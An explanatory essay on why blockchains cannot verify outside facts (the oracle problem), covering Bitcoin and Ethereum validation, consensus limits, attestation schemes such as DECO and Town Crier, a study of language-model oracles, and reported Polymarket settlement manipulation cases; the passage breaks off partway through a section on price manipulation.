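# Why a blockchain cannot check that its data are true, and why automated systems depend on what people specify

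## What a blockchain checks before it accepts an entry

A blockchain is a shared, append-only record that many computers keep by following the same rules for accepting entries. The first one, Bitcoin, started in 2009 and records payments in its own currency. Later ones, most notably Ethereum, also store and run programs. Their designers have proposed using them for property titles, crop insurance and voting, partly because nobody can rewrite the record unnoticed. But a record that is hard to alter can still have been false from the day someone entered it, and the rules for accepting entries do not test what an entry says about the world. A second limit applies to every automated system. A program is correct only relative to a statement of what it should do, and people write that statement for purposes that the program does not contain.

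Bitcoin's inventor, who used the name Satoshi Nakamoto, designed it to solve a narrow problem. Anyone who accepts electronic money needs to know that the payer has not already spent it elsewhere. Banks solve this by keeping the records, which everyone else trusts. Nakamoto (2008), in *Bitcoin P2P e-cash paper*, a message to a mailing list, offered electronic cash "with no trusted third party". The paper announced in that message, *Bitcoin*, describes a system for electronic transactions "without relying on trust", meaning here trust in a bookkeeper. The promise holds up fairly well for payments in bitcoin, but it is much less clear what it means when a blockchain records something other than its own coins.

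### One payment

The *Ethereum Whitepaper* (2014), Ethereum's founding document, gives an example in which Alice wants to send Bob 11.7 bitcoins. Bitcoin's ledger records unspent outputs rather than account balances. Each output is an amount of money with a condition on who may spend it. Alice finds three outputs that belong to her, worth 6, 4 and 2 bitcoins. Her transaction spends all three and creates two new outputs, 11.7 for Bob and 0.3 for herself as change.

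Alice then signs the transaction with a digital signature, which uses two keys, a private one that she keeps secret and a public one that anyone may see. She produces the signature with the private key, and anyone can check it using only the public key. The signature covers the content of the transaction, so the check fails if someone changes the amount or the payee on the way.

Every computer in the network (a node) now runs the same test. The *Ethereum Whitepaper* writes it as a function, APPLY(S, TX), which takes the current state S, here the set of unspent outputs, and a transaction TX, and returns either a new state or an error. It returns an error in three cases:

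- an output that Alice wants to spend is not in S, because it never existed or she has spent it already;
- a signature does not match the owner of the output;
- the new outputs add up to more than the old ones.

Otherwise the function removes the three old outputs and adds the two new ones. The Bitcoin Wiki's *Protocol rules* gives a longer list of checks, including limits on size and format and a rule that nobody can spend newly minted coins until they have 100 confirmations. All these checks are arithmetic on the transaction and earlier entries.

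Nodes called miners gather waiting transactions into a block. Each block contains a hash of its contents and a hash of the block before it. A hash is a short number computed from any amount of data, and even the slightest change to the data produces a different number. If someone edits a payment a year later, the hash of its block changes and no longer matches the one stored in the next block, so anyone who checks can detect the edit.

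Hash links alone would not stop a forger, who could recompute all the later hashes in moments. Bitcoin uses proof of work to make this recomputation much slower. A block is valid only if its hash falls below a target number, and the only way to find such a block is to keep changing a spare field and trying again. The *Ethereum Whitepaper* estimates that this took about 2^69 attempts on average in 2014. The network resets the target every 2,016 blocks so that a new block appears roughly every ten minutes.

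Signatures and hashes cannot stop Alice from signing two transactions that spend the same coins, one paying Bob and one paying herself. Each would be valid without the other, so the nodes need to agree on which came first. The procedure they use to settle on one version of the record is called consensus. In Bitcoin, nodes follow the chain of blocks with the most computational work behind it. To reverse her payment to Bob, Alice would have to build a rival chain with more work than the honest one.

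Nakamoto calculated Alice's chance of catching up. If the attacker finds the next block with probability q and the honest miners find it with a larger probability p, the chance of ever making up a deficit of z blocks is (q/p)^z. Bob cannot see how many blocks Alice has mined in secret, so the full calculation averages over her likely progress. An attacker with a tenth of the computing power succeeds about 20% of the time if Bob waits for one block and about 0.02% of the time if he waits for six. To bring the risk under 0.1%, Bob must wait for 24 blocks against an attacker with 30% of the power and 340 blocks against one with 45%. An attacker with half the power or more eventually catches up. In 2022 Ethereum replaced proof of work with proof of stake, which does the same job but weighs nodes by how much of the currency they hold.

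Nakamoto pointed out that even an attacker with most of the computing power, who can outrun the honest chain, cannot create money or spend other people's coins, because nodes would reject the block. The attacker can only take back a recent payment of their own. Nodes use consensus to choose one history from among those that already obey the rules.

These checks refer to very little outside the ledger. Sharp (2026) wrote out Bitcoin's rules for blocks as 34 conditions, each either true or false of a given block, leaving aside the inner workings of scripts, the small programs that set spending conditions. *Hornet Update*, the announcement of this work, prints fifteen of the conditions, and fourteen of them concern only the block, the chain before it and the protocol's own settings. The other requires a block's timestamp to be at most two hours ahead of the network's time. Another rule requires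 the timestamp to be later than the median of the previous eleven. The nodes therefore accept a rough bound even for the time of day, which every computer has some means of measuring.

### One program

A smart contract is a program stored on a blockchain that every participating computer runs in the same way. Many are closer to vending machines than to the legal agreements the name suggests. The *Ethereum Whitepaper* gives a two-line example that takes a slot number and a value, then stores the value in that slot if it is empty.

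A user sends this contract 10 ether (Ethereum's currency), the number 2 and the word CHARLIE. The user also offers to pay 0.001 ether for each unit of computation, called gas, up to 2,000 units. A node first checks the signature and confirms that the sender can cover the 2 ether of gas. It deducts 850 units for the transaction's 170 bytes and moves the 10 ether to the contract. Then it runs the code, finds slot 2 empty and writes CHARLIE into it, which uses 187 units. The sender gets back the remaining 963 units as 0.963 ether. The gas limit exists because a program might loop forever, and there is no general way to tell in advance which programs will.

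Every node that validates a block reruns the contract's code, including a computer that joins years later and works through the old blocks. In the *Ethereum Whitepaper*'s design, the block also carries a hash of the state that should result, and a node rejects the block if its own result differs. Execution must therefore be deterministic, meaning that the same starting state and input always give the same output. If one node gets 3 and another gets 7 from the same transaction (figures from *Oracles*, a page of Ethereum's public documentation), they no longer agree on the state of the ledger, which defeats the purpose of the system.

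If a contract could request the price of ether in dollars from a website, two nodes that sent the request a few seconds apart might receive different prices. A node that replayed the block a year later would receive the price at that time, or an error message if the site had closed. Contract code therefore cannot fetch outside data, and Bitcoin's scripts have the same restriction. *From Reality Keys to Oraclize* (Caldarelli, 2023), a history based on interviews with early developers, reports that Nakamoto pointed out, a few days before sending a last email, that outside data could split the chain if they differed between nodes. Nakamoto allowed one exception, for a condition that is false until a set time and true from then on.

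### Coins and harvests

The checks establish a good deal, and each of them stops at a definite place.

| Check | What it establishes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Signature | Someone with a particular private key approved exactly this content | Who that was, whether they stole the key, whether the content is true |
| Old outputs exist and are unspent | The money comes from valid earlier entries | What the payer received in return |
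| Position in the chain | This entry came before that one | Whether the events they describe happened in that order |
| Hash links and proof of work | Nobody has altered the entry since, short of redoing the work | Whether it was right to begin with |
| Rerunning the contract | The result follows from the code and the stored inputs | Whether the inputs match the world, and whether the code does what its users wanted |

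For coins, most of the right-hand column does no harm. Nakamoto defines a coin as a chain of digital signatures, so the entry does not describe a physical object, such as metal in a vault, that it could get wrong. If the accepted ledger assigns 11.7 bitcoins to Bob's key, whoever holds that key can spend them, and nothing else could make the entry inaccurate. A thief who holds the key has wronged Bob, but the ledger is still accurate.

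The blockchain does not check what Bob gives in exchange. A lecturer in an MIT OpenCourseWare course uses the example of buying cookies with bitcoin, where the participants' balances are internal to the system but the delivery of the cookies is not. Similarly, an entry recording 400 tonnes of wheat in a silo can have a valid signature, be in its proper place in the chain and remain unaltered for decades while the silo is half empty. The *Ethereum Whitepaper* imagines a crop insurance contract for a farmer in Iowa that pays more the less it rains. Nodes can confirm that the policy exists, that the contract holds enough money and that it applied the payout formula correctly, but they cannot confirm how much it rained, because rainfall is not part of the ledger's state. Neither is the winner of a US presidential election, on which Alice bets 20 ether in an example from *Oracles*. Caldarelli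 (2025), in *Can Artificial Intelligence solve the blockchain oracle problem?*, distinguishes the integrity of data once they are on the chain, which a blockchain can guarantee, from their veracity, which it cannot. Better checks would not close this gap, for reasons that need a separate argument.

Some claims that seem to be only about the ledger are partly about the outside world. Nodes can check that slot 2 contains the word CHARLIE, but not that the person who put it there is called Charlie. Prices can raise the same problem. Some exchanges run entirely as smart contracts, which hold a pool of two currencies and set the price from the ratio between the reserves. Every node computes the same ratio, so the price in that pool is beyond dispute. But a lending contract that uses this price as the currency's value relies on a claim about the wider market. *The Oracle Problem* (2023), a blog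 post on such exchanges, explains that the pool price stays close to the market price only because traders keep buying the currency where it is cheap and selling it where it is expensive.

### The oracle

The usual name for whatever brings outside facts into a blockchain, "oracle", dates from the summer of 2011. Nakamoto's own idea of a contract didn't need an oracle because, according to *Two thousand years of the oracle problem* (2025), the signers themselves had to know and agree on the data. Mike Hearn, an early Bitcoin developer, wanted contracts that could respond to events. His example in *Contract*, a page on the Bitcoin wiki, is an old man who wants his grandson to inherit either when the grandson turns 18 or when the old man dies, whichever comes first.

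For the birthday, the man signs a transaction with a lock time, and the nodes will not accept it before that date. His death needs a different method because, in Hearn's words, "Bitcoin nodes cannot measure arbitrary conditions". He locks the money so that two signatures release it, the grandson's and that of a server called an oracle. He also stores the hash of a short expression stating that John Smith, born on 2 January 1950, has died. When the man dies, the grandson sends the expression to the oracle. The oracle confirms that it matches the stored hash, finds out by whatever means it has whether the man is dead, and signs if he is. The nodes then check the two signatures, and would accept them even if John Smith were alive and the oracle had been mistaken or bribed.

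An oracle is any person, device or service that reports outside facts to a blockchain. On Ethereum, it usually writes its report into a contract's storage, so that every node reads the same number and execution stays deterministic. The blockchain still has to rely on the report and cannot check that it is true, which is known as the oracle problem. Early developers saw this problem at once. One of them, Gavin Andresen, asked whether using an oracle wasn't "cheating", but conceded that all the really interesting contracts he could think of needed outside data. Hearn never built an oracle. The first working service that Caldarelli's history records, Reality Keys, opened in early 2014. It answered yes-or-no questions, and at first its own staff looked up the answers.

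Writers disagree about where the word "oracle" came from. *Swarm Oracle* (Pacheco, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) traces it to Alan Turing's oracle machines, imaginary devices that solve problems no algorithm can. *The Oracle Problem* traces it to the oracles of ancient Greece, whose pronouncements people also had to take on trust. Hearn told Caldarelli that it probably came from cryptography, where a "random oracle" is an idealised black box that answers queries. Hearn's account deserves the most weight because Hearn chose the word, though Hearn offered it as a guess.

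The problem is much older than blockchains. *The Oracle Problem* dates programmers' use of "garbage in, garbage out" to at least 1957. In an 1864 memoir, Charles Babbage, who designed mechanical computers, recalls that a member of each House of Parliament had asked him: "if you put into the machine wrong figures, will the right answers come out?" Babbage professed not to understand what confusion could prompt the question. But he wrote that one could build the Analytical Engine so that an operator could stop it at any point and move its wheels to other digits, and it would still make the next calculation "with perfect truth". He thought this property useless because the whole mechanism ought to be kept behind glass, under lock and key. Like the glass and lock, a blockchain's hashes and consensus protect figures after someone has entered them, but don't ensure that the figures were right in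 the first place.

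## Why agreement among computers does not make an entry true

A smart contract might insure a house by a river, paying 10,000 dollars' worth of ether if the water at a named bridge rises above 4 metres at any time in March. The contract needs the water level in a form that gives every node the same number, which is a problem of access. That number must also be the real height of the river, which is a problem of truth. Engineers can solve the access problem without making any progress on the truth problem, but writers on oracles often treat the two as one, partly because using an oracle is the usual response to both.

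### Getting the number

Contracts on Ethereum cannot look up the water level, so somebody has to send it to them in a transaction, as O'Reilly's *Chapter 11. Oracles*, from a book on Ethereum, explains. Contracts on another blockchain, the Internet Computer, can query websites, as its documentation, *HTTPS outcalls*, describes. When a contract requests a water level, every node in the group that runs it, typically 13 nodes, sends its own request to the website. The responses often differ in trivial ways, such as a timestamp, so each node runs a short function, supplied by the contract's author, that removes everything except the figure the contract needs. If at least two thirds of the nodes (nine of the 13) have the same result, the contract receives it. Otherwise the call fails. Some figures, such as live prices, change too fast for the nodes to match, so the contract can instead request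 the individual responses and take their median.

The documentation recommends this method as a replacement for oracles in most uses. But the website still reports an outside fact to the blockchain, and the documentation lists the target server among the parties that users have to trust. If the site gives the river's level as 4.3 metres when it is actually 2.1, all 13 nodes will fetch 4.3 and agree on it.

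On chains without this feature, somebody has to carry the answer from the website to the contract. Hacking Distributed's *Town Crier* (2017), a blog post announcing an oracle service, illustrates the problem this creates with insurance against flight delays. Carol, who works for the insurer, looks up Alice's flight on a site that everyone involved trusts. Her secure connection assures her that the answer came from that site, but the site does not sign its data, so she cannot prove to anyone else that she is passing on what it sent. An attestation, which is cryptographic proof of where a message came from and that it was not altered on the way, can solve this problem. The contract still relies on the site to be right about whether the flight was late.

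### What agreement guarantees

Computer scientists encountered this limit decades before blockchains existed. *Reaching Agreement in the Presence of Faults* (Pease, Shostak and Lamport, 1980) describes processors that must agree on the value of a sensor whose reading keeps changing, so each processor gets a slightly different value. If all the processors work, they can exchange their values and compute some kind of average. A faulty processor can prevent agreement by sending different values to different processors, so that they calculate different averages.

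The general form of the puzzle is called the Byzantine generals problem. A commander sends an order to several lieutenants, and any of them, including the commander, may be a traitor. A solution must ensure that all loyal lieutenants follow the same order, and that this is the commander's order if the commander is loyal. In a computer system, the commander is whatever supplies the input, such as a radar in a missile defence system, and the lieutenants are the processors that use that input.

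If the radar is broken, the processors no longer have to follow it as they would a loyal commander. The procedure still makes all the working processors use the same value, but that value may be meaningless. To agree on a value, the processors have to exchange messages. Connecting them all to one wire would not be enough, because a faulty device can put a marginal signal on the wire that some processors read as 0 and others as 1. To get the right value, a designer has to install several radars, and the processors then need an agreement procedure so that they all use the same set of readings.

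Consensus on a blockchain offers the same kind of guarantee. The economist Gans (2019) points out in *The Fine Print in Smart Contracts* that this guarantee does not imply that the information on the ledger is "The Truth".

### The same messages in a wet March and a dry one

The limit does not come from any weakness in a particular consensus procedure. A short argument covers all of them:

1. The ledger's state is a function of the messages it receives. The same messages in the same order always produce the same state.
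2. For many outside facts, someone can send the same messages whether or not the fact holds.
3. The ledger can therefore end in the same state in both cases, and no rule for accepting entries is right in both.

An example contract in *Oracles*, written by the developer Pedro Costa, names three reporters in advance and accepts an answer once two of them have sent identical text. If the flood policy uses this rule and the river rises to 4.3 metres, two reporters send "4.3" and the homeowner is paid. If the river never passes 2.1 metres but the homeowner has bribed two reporters to send "4.3", the contract receives the same text and pays the same amount. A stricter rule that rejected these two reports would also reject them after a real flood, because the text would be identical.

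The insurer could ask for more, such as a third report, a photograph or a reading from another gauge. Each of these is another message, and it helps only if nobody could send it in a dry March. Let M(flood) be the set of all message sequences that people could send if the river floods, and M(dry) the set they could send if it does not. A rule gives one verdict on each sequence, so its verdict on a sequence in both sets is wrong in one of the two cases. A rule that never pays by mistake can therefore pay only on sequences that are in M(flood) but not in M(dry). If there are no such sequences, it can never pay.

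In *An Ambiguous State Machine*, Stephenson (2025) uses decision theory to describe the problem. A blockchain may be unable to distinguish states of the world as finely as the people who deal with it, and they can exploit the difference. The homeowner can see the river, but the contract has a single category for both Marches. Stephenson proposes a mechanism that removes this advantage by making outcomes depend on numbers that nobody can predict, even statistically. This may protect the contract from exploitation, but the contract still lacks the information about the river.

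Reports can still be evidence, since the argument requires only that someone can send a false one, and false reports may be rare. But even rare false reports can cause a large share of payouts. Suppose that the river floods one March in 50, and that the reporters announce a flood in 99% of the wet Marches and 1% of the dry ones. Over 5,000 such policies, 100 houses flood and 99 of their owners receive a payout. Of the other 4,900 owners, 49 receive one by mistake, so about a third of all payouts are wrong. Schemes that pay people for honest reports are meant to reduce this share by lowering the rate of false alarms, but that rate depends on the reporters' honesty and equipment, and the nodes cannot check either.

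### Nodes that look for themselves

A ledger's state can depend on more than messages, because nodes are physical machines and could have sensors. *Permissionless Consensus* (2023), a mathematical treatment of open networks, models each participant's next state as depending on its present state, the messages it receives, the time and the responses of "oracles". In this literature, oracles are idealised components of the protocol, not services that report news. Bitcoin nodes already make one observation of their own when they compare a block's timestamp with their clocks. Pacheco and colleagues propose a swarm of robots that could detect, for instance, whether a fire has broken out, and then agree on a result for a blockchain to use.

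If every node's owner could see the bridge, each node could reject a false report, because its inputs would differ between a wet March and a dry one. The timestamp rule works this way. But few nodes have a gauge at the bridge, and the rest receive a robot's reading as a message they cannot check against the river. A node that joins the network ten years later can rerun the contract, but it cannot go back and measure the river either.

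### Facts that carry their own proof

Some facts can be proved by a message alone, because nobody could produce that message unless the fact were true.

The standard case is a hash preimage, the data from which someone computed a given hash. A contract can store the hash of a secret and pay whoever sends the secret. With a good hash function, nobody can feasibly work back from the hash to data that match it, so a match shows that the sender had the secret. Hearn's inheritance contract also stored a hash, but a match there shows only that the grandson sent the expression his grandfather had chosen, not that the grandfather has died.

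A contract can also check the result of a computation. If it offers a reward for the factors of 8,051, it can multiply 83 by 97 to confirm that they are correct, whoever sent them. Proof of work comes closer to the physical world, since a block hash below the target is good statistical evidence that somebody used chip time and electricity. *The Economic Limits of Permissionless Consensus* (2024) treats mining chips, and the memory chips that some other protocols rely on, as external resources that a formal model can represent.

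A contract can only partly check events on another blockchain. Someone can send an Ethereum contract a Bitcoin block's header, a short summary that contains its hashes, along with the further hashes that tie a particular payment to that block. The contract can check all this arithmetic, but it cannot detect that Bitcoin's nodes have since moved to a rival chain with more work unless somebody sends it that chain too. Caldarelli therefore counts communication between blockchains as an extension of the oracle problem. The problem is milder here than with the river, because a forger has to pay for the computing work in the false blocks, and a single honest person can expose the forgery by sending the chain with more work, which the contract can check by arithmetic alone.

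All these facts concern data or the effort of producing it. A blockchain cannot check the height of a river in the same way, because a person can type any number that a gauge can send. Sending the secret proves that somebody knows it, but no message could prove that nobody does. The most a contract can do is pay out if nobody has sent the secret by a certain block.

The insurer could avoid this difficulty by changing which fact triggers payment. If the policy pays whenever the national weather service publishes a flood warning signed with its key, the nodes can check the condition completely. But payment then depends on the warning rather than the flood. If the service fails to warn of a flood that damages the house, the contract correctly pays the homeowner nothing.

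### Five reporters or one

The usual way to make reports more reliable is to collect several. Suppose five reporters each say whether the water passed 4 metres, and the contract accepts the majority's answer. Each reporter is right 90% of the time, and their errors are independent, meaning that one reporter's mistake doesn't make another's more likely. All five are right 59.0% of the time, exactly four are right 32.8% of the time and exactly three are right 7.3% of the time. The majority is therefore right about 99.1% of the time, compared with 90% for a single reporter.

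If all five reporters copy the same weather website, and the website is right 90% of the time, the majority is also right 90% of the time. Five thousand reporters copying it would do no better. If the five copy the site half the time and check the weather themselves the other half, the majority is right 94.6% of the time, but it still makes more than six times as many errors as it would if the reporters were always independent. Voting can even make the result worse. When five independent reporters are each right only 40% of the time, the majority is right in 31.7% of cases.

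The contract receives five matching messages whether the reporters checked the river or copied each other. According to *Oracles*, making reporters stake money on their answers cannot prevent "freeloading" (copying another reporter's data) or "lazy validation" (following the majority without checking). One person might also control all five keys. The nodes cannot verify that the reporters are independent, because that too is a fact outside the blockchain.

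Oracle networks often use the median for quantities such as a water level. Augustine, Chatterjee and colleagues (2025) formally state the guarantee this provides in *Distributed Download from an External Data Source in Asynchronous Faulty Settings*. Each node queries 2b + 1 sources, of which at most b are corrupt, and takes the median. At least b + 1 answers are then honest, so the median lies between the lowest and highest honest answers. With three honest gauges at 2.0, 2.1 and 2.2 metres and two corrupt ones at 9.0, the median is 2.2. If a third gauge is corrupted and also gives 9.0, the median becomes 9.0.

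This protects against a lying minority, but only if the number of corrupt sources stays within the assumed limit. It also guarantees only that the published value falls within the range that honest sources report. If every gauge on the river came from the same factory and read two metres too high, the published figure would satisfy the guarantee and still be two metres too high.

*Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (Kota, 2026) measured how much shared errors matter when the reporters are language models. Kota gave three models from different companies the same articles on each of 1,189 questions about real events and asked them to determine what had happened. The questions came from Kalshi, an exchange where people bet on such questions. Each model was right 81 to 82% of the time. A majority vote was right 82.93% of the time, half a percentage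 point more than the best single model. It would have been right about 91% of the time if the models' errors had been independent. The three models agreed on 978 questions and were wrong on about 114 of those. With independent errors at the same rates, all three would have been wrong together on about seven questions.

One question was whether the actor Glen Powell would host an episode of the 51st season of *Saturday Night Live*, which he did. The search had returned ten articles about that season's hosts, but none mentioned Powell, and all three models answered no. Better models would make fewer reasoning mistakes, but they still could not learn from those articles that Powell was a host.

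Kota also let the models read one another's reasoning and revise their answers. On the 58 questions where they agreed only after this exchange, they were right 56.9% of the time, not much better than a coin toss. Accuracy over all questions in this arrangement was about 76%. The models changed 45 right answers to wrong ones and 43 wrong answers to right ones, a net loss of two. Most of the shortfall must therefore have been there before the exchange, although Kota attributes it to confident but mistaken arguments.

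### People also depend on reports

*Farewell to Westphalia* (Hope and Ludlow, 2025), a book in favour of governing communities by blockchain, compares oracles to sense organs. It presents the oracle problem as a version of the old philosophical question of how people can rely on their senses to tell them about the external world. This suggests an objection, because if the argument about the two Marches counts against a ledger, it seems to count equally against people. A clerk at an ordinary insurance company also decides from messages, and a homeowner can write the same letter in a dry March as in a wet one.

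The objection is correct that the argument applies not just to blockchains but to any clerk, court or program that follows a fixed rule and receives only what others choose to send. The argument shows only that no such rule is infallible, which insurers already assume about their own claims departments. It does not follow that ledger entries are worthless, or that nobody can know whether a river flooded. But putting a flood policy on a blockchain does not remove the need to trust whoever reports the flood.

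The clerk and the contract also differ in practice. A clerk who doubts the letter can send someone to the house, who can decide on the spot whether to check the mud on the walls, the neighbour's cellar or the debris under the bridge. A dishonest homeowner does not know which of these to fake, and faking them all might cost more than the policy pays. The visit therefore produces evidence that would be hard to fake if March had been dry. A program can imitate part of this, for example by choosing its reporters at random, but somebody has to think of the questions beforehand. Institutions can also reopen a case when they learn that a report was false.

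Like a smart contract, and unlike a visiting inspector, a court generally has to rely on evidence that others supply. Gans separates the cost of confirming for oneself that something has happened from the cost of proving it to a third party, who will want hard evidence, such as a validated receipt or a trusted audit. A homeowner standing in a flooded kitchen knows it has flooded but still has to convince the court or the contract. Gans argues that digital technology often lowers the cost of confirming but can raise the cost of proving, because digital records are typically easier to tamper with. A blockchain helps protect a record from tampering only after the record exists.

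Hope and Ludlow accept that oracles can never provide certainty, but argue that a longer trail of records makes the information more reliable. For example, a contract for a delivery of orange juice could require records from the farm, the trucks, the factory, its quality inspectors and the shop, so that faking a delivery would take "an epic conspiracy".

A longer trail of records is more trustworthy when the records check one another, so that a lie at one step would show up at the next, but not when one bad step is enough to spoil the result. The paper gives the example of a trucker who disables the GPS, sells the good juice to another customer and delivers something worse. If a correct result depends on ten separate steps, and each record is independently right 99% of the time, all ten are right only about 90% of the time. The length of the trail matters less than the number of people who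 would have to lie together, which depends on who employs the inspectors and who unloads the trucks.

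## What signatures and sensors can vouch for

A trail of records is only as useful as the reports in it, and trusting a report can mean believing that it is authentic, accurate or undistorted. Suppose the flood contract receives a river reading of 4.3 metres, labelled as coming from the national weather service. The reading is authentic if the service sent it and nobody altered it on the way. It is accurate if the river was at 4.3 metres. It is undistorted if nobody changed the river's level to influence the payout.

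A reading can have one of these properties and lack the others. A bribed reporter who invents a figure and puts the service's name on it has produced an inauthentic reading, even if the river happens to be at that height. If the gauge has slipped down its post, the service's own reading is authentic but wrong. If a homeowner persuades the operator of an upstream dam to open the gates for an hour, the river does reach 4.3 metres and the service reports it correctly, but the insurer pays for a flood that its customer arranged. Cryptography can establish only that a reading is authentic. It does this well, using several methods that differ in whom the user has to trust.

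### Proving where a message came from

The simplest method is for the weather service to attach a digital signature to each line of data, such as "gauge 12, 14 March, 15:00, 4.3 metres". Anyone can then submit the signed line to the contract, which checks the signature against the service's public key, just as nodes check Alice's payment to Bob. The date and the gauge number have to be part of the signed text, or somebody could submit a genuine reading from a wetter year. Users have to trust the service to guard its key.

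Signatures also require a service that is willing to sign. Zhang, Maram and colleagues (2019), in *DECO*, object that a website has to change its software to sign data, and can then choose which data to sign. They wanted anyone to be able to produce a proof from an ordinary web session without the website's help.

An ordinary session does not provide one. In TLS, the protocol that protects most web traffic, the website proves its identity with a signature at the start of a session, and the two sides then compute a shared secret key. From then on, the website adds to each message a short tag computed from the message and the key. In the earlier flight-delay example, a matching tag convinces Carol, the insurer's employee, because only she and the website could have made it and she knows that she didn't. It cannot convince Alice, because Carol could have typed in any arrival time and computed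 the tag herself. A screenshot would not convince Alice either, since it is even easier to forge.

Town Crier, the oracle service whose announcement used that example, relies on trusted hardware, a sealed area inside a processor that even the computer's owner is not supposed to be able to read or change. A program in the sealed area opens the web session and signs what it receives with a key that never leaves the area. Users have to trust the chip's manufacturer and hope that nobody breaks into the sealed area. In 2019, Zhang and colleagues noted that recently discovered attacks on such hardware might put some users off Intel's version, SGX.

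Their own system, DECO, needs no special chip. It splits the key instead:

1. Carol and a verifier open the session together. The website sees one ordinary visitor, but Carol and the verifier each hold only half of the key that makes the tags.
2. They compute the tag for Carol's request jointly, using a technique that keeps each half hidden from the other party. The website sends its reply.
3. Carol sends the verifier a commitment, a piece of data that ties her to the reply she received without revealing it.
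4. Only then does the verifier hand over its half of the key. Carol can now check the tag and prove things about the reply, but it is too late for her to swap it for another.

In the 2019 tests, opening the session took 2.85 seconds, sending the request took 2.52, and the proofs took another 3 to 13. Carol can reveal one line of the reply, or prove a statement about it, and keep the rest secret. For example, someone could use an official website to prove she is over 18 without giving her date of birth. But if a page gives today's river level as 2.1 metres and the 1995 record as 4.3, Carol could reveal only "4.3 metres" and pass it off as today's level. DECO therefore also makes her prove where on the page the line appears.

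A smart contract cannot take part in this exchange, so an oracle operator must act as the verifier and report the result. If the operator colludes with Carol, they hold both halves of the key between them and can forge any reply. Zhang and colleagues suggest using several independent operators and requiring a majority to agree. Their formal model also assumes "an honest server", whose answer counts as the truth.

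Some facts aren't on any website, but a device such as a gauge or a camera can record them. The manufacturer can build a private key into the device so that it signs each reading or picture as it takes it. The signature shows which device recorded the data and that nobody has edited them since. But if somebody holds an old flood photograph in front of the lens, the camera will sign the picture it takes, so the signature doesn't prove that there was a flood when the picture was taken.

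| Method | What a valid proof establishes | What users still have to trust |
|---|---|---|
| The source signs its data | Someone with the source's key approved this text | The source's care with its key, and its knowledge of the facts |
| Trusted hardware (Town Crier) | A known program received this text from a known website | The chip's maker, the seal and the website |
| Split session key (DECO) | The website sent this text in a real session | The verifier, who must not collude with the prover, and the website |
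| Signed sensor or camera | This device recorded these data | The device's maker, and everyone who can get near the device |

### A thermometer at Charles de Gaulle

Polymarket is a betting site whose contracts settle on a blockchain. In April 2026, it offered daily bets on the highest temperature in Paris and settled them with readings from one weather station at Charles de Gaulle airport, run by the national weather service, Météo-France. On 15 April the station recorded 18.8°C in the late afternoon, and the temperature began to fall. Then, according to Insurance Journal's *France Probes Weather Data Tampering After Surge in Polymarket Bets* (2026), the reading jumped from 16.9°C to 21.9°C in 12 minutes, while the humidity fell sharply. The reading had also jumped by 4°C on the evening of 6 April, and each spike became that day's high.

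Bets on those two days totalled about $1.4 million, and each day drew more than twice the usual amount. One bettor staked $119 against a high of 18°C on 15 April. Michigan Public's *French police probe suspected weather device tampering after odd Polymarket bet* (2026) reports that the bettor made a profit of $21,398 and later deleted the account. DL News' *Polymarket bettors bag big win betting on the weather* reports that an account less than a month old won nearly $14,000 by betting $735 on 21°C for 6 April.

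The readings, the payouts and Météo-France's response are all documented. Météo-France filed a complaint with the airport police, alleging tampering with an automated data system. It told DL News that it acted after "physical findings regarding one of our instruments" and an analysis of the data. The analytics firm Bubblemaps found that no other station in the area had recorded the jump on 15 April. Ruben Hallali, a meteorologist who had also reported the anomaly, said that weather does not produce such a jump on its own.

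There are only suspicions about how it happened. Hallali thought a portable heat source held near the sensor for a few minutes would have been enough. The hairdryer story in many headlines came from online forums, where other users suggested a lighter. Euronews (2026) described the story as an unverified rumour. None of these reports names a culprit or connects the winning bettors with the airport.

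If somebody did heat the sensor, a signature would not have helped, because a thermometer that signs its readings would have signed 21.9°C as readily as 16.9°C. Whether to call the reading inaccurate or distorted depends on what people think the bet was about. The reading was wrong as a statement about the weather in Paris, but the rules referred to the highest reading at one station, and the heated thermometer may well have been that warm.

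Hallali noticed the spike quickly because his firm certifies weather data for parametric insurance. Such contracts, including the flood policy, pay out when a measurement crosses a threshold, without proof of loss. Pilots and air traffic controllers use the same station's readings for take-offs and landings, so tampering with it to win a bet may also endanger aircraft. On 19 April, Polymarket switched its Paris bets to another single station, at Le Bourget airport.

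### An intersection in Myrnohrad

In November 2025, Polymarket customers had bet $1.3 million on whether Russia would capture the Ukrainian town of Myrnohrad by the middle of the month. The site settled such bets using an online map from the Institute for the Study of War, a think tank in Washington. On 15 November the map changed to show a Russian advance. Responsible Statecraft's *Think tanker altered Ukraine war map before big Polymarket payout* says the new map showed Russia holding a key intersection, though there was no other sign that Russia had captured it. Customers who had bet on a Russian capture made profits of up to 33,000%, and the advance disappeared from the map. Ukrainian troops were still fighting for the town when the article was published.

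Two days later, the Institute for the Study of War published its *Statement on ISW Mapping Methodology* (2025), which calls the change "an unauthorized and unapproved edit", dates it to the night of 15 to 16 November, Washington time, and says staff removed it before the next day's work began. The statement apologises to readers and does not mention betting. Separately, the institute told reporters that it strongly disapproved of bets on the war and had never agreed to let its maps be used to settle them.

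404 Media's *'Unauthorized' Edit to Ukraine's Frontline Maps Point to Polymarket's War Betting* puts the edit before 10:48 UTC on 15 November (5:48 a.m. in Washington), well before the night the institute names. Responsible Statecraft noticed that the institute had removed a researcher's name from its website on 18 November, and a source told it that the institute had fired the researcher. The institute did not confirm the firing, and nobody has publicly established why the person made the edit.

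This map would have passed every attestation method in the table. It came from the institute's own website and editing system, and a DECO proof of the session would have been valid. The fault was inside the institute, where one person could publish something colleagues had not approved. An organisation can guard against that with internal rules, as the institute did. Its map now carries one note while staff are editing and another when the day's changes are final. A contract that waited for the second note would not have used an edit made in the night, provided the person who made it could not also post that note.

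### A price that traders can push

In Paris and Myrnohrad, the record did not match reality. When the record is of a market price, people can change the price itself. *Settlement Manipulation in Prediction Markets* (Dai, Jia and Yu, 2026) studies a Polymarket contract that pays a dollar if bitcoin's price at the end of a five-minute round is at least as high as at the beginning, and nothing otherwise. A new round starts every five minutes, day and night. Anyone who holds the contract can also buy or sell bitcoin just before the round ends.

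The reference price came from Chainlink, a network of oracle operators, and already had a good deal of redundancy. Several data firms each compute an average price across many exchanges, weighted by trade size. Each operator takes the median of these averages, and the network publishes the median across operators. A trader can still shift the result by pushing the price on Binance, the largest exchange, because other traders profit from price gaps between exchanges and close them within seconds, which spreads the change to the other exchanges. Even then, the exchanges all report real trades, and the oracle combines them correctly.

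Pushing the price by a few hundredths of a percent could decide many rounds, because in half of all rounds it moved by less than 0.066% between opening and close. The typical round had about 105,000 one-dollar contracts on Polymarket, while $3.15 million of bitcoin traded on Binance.

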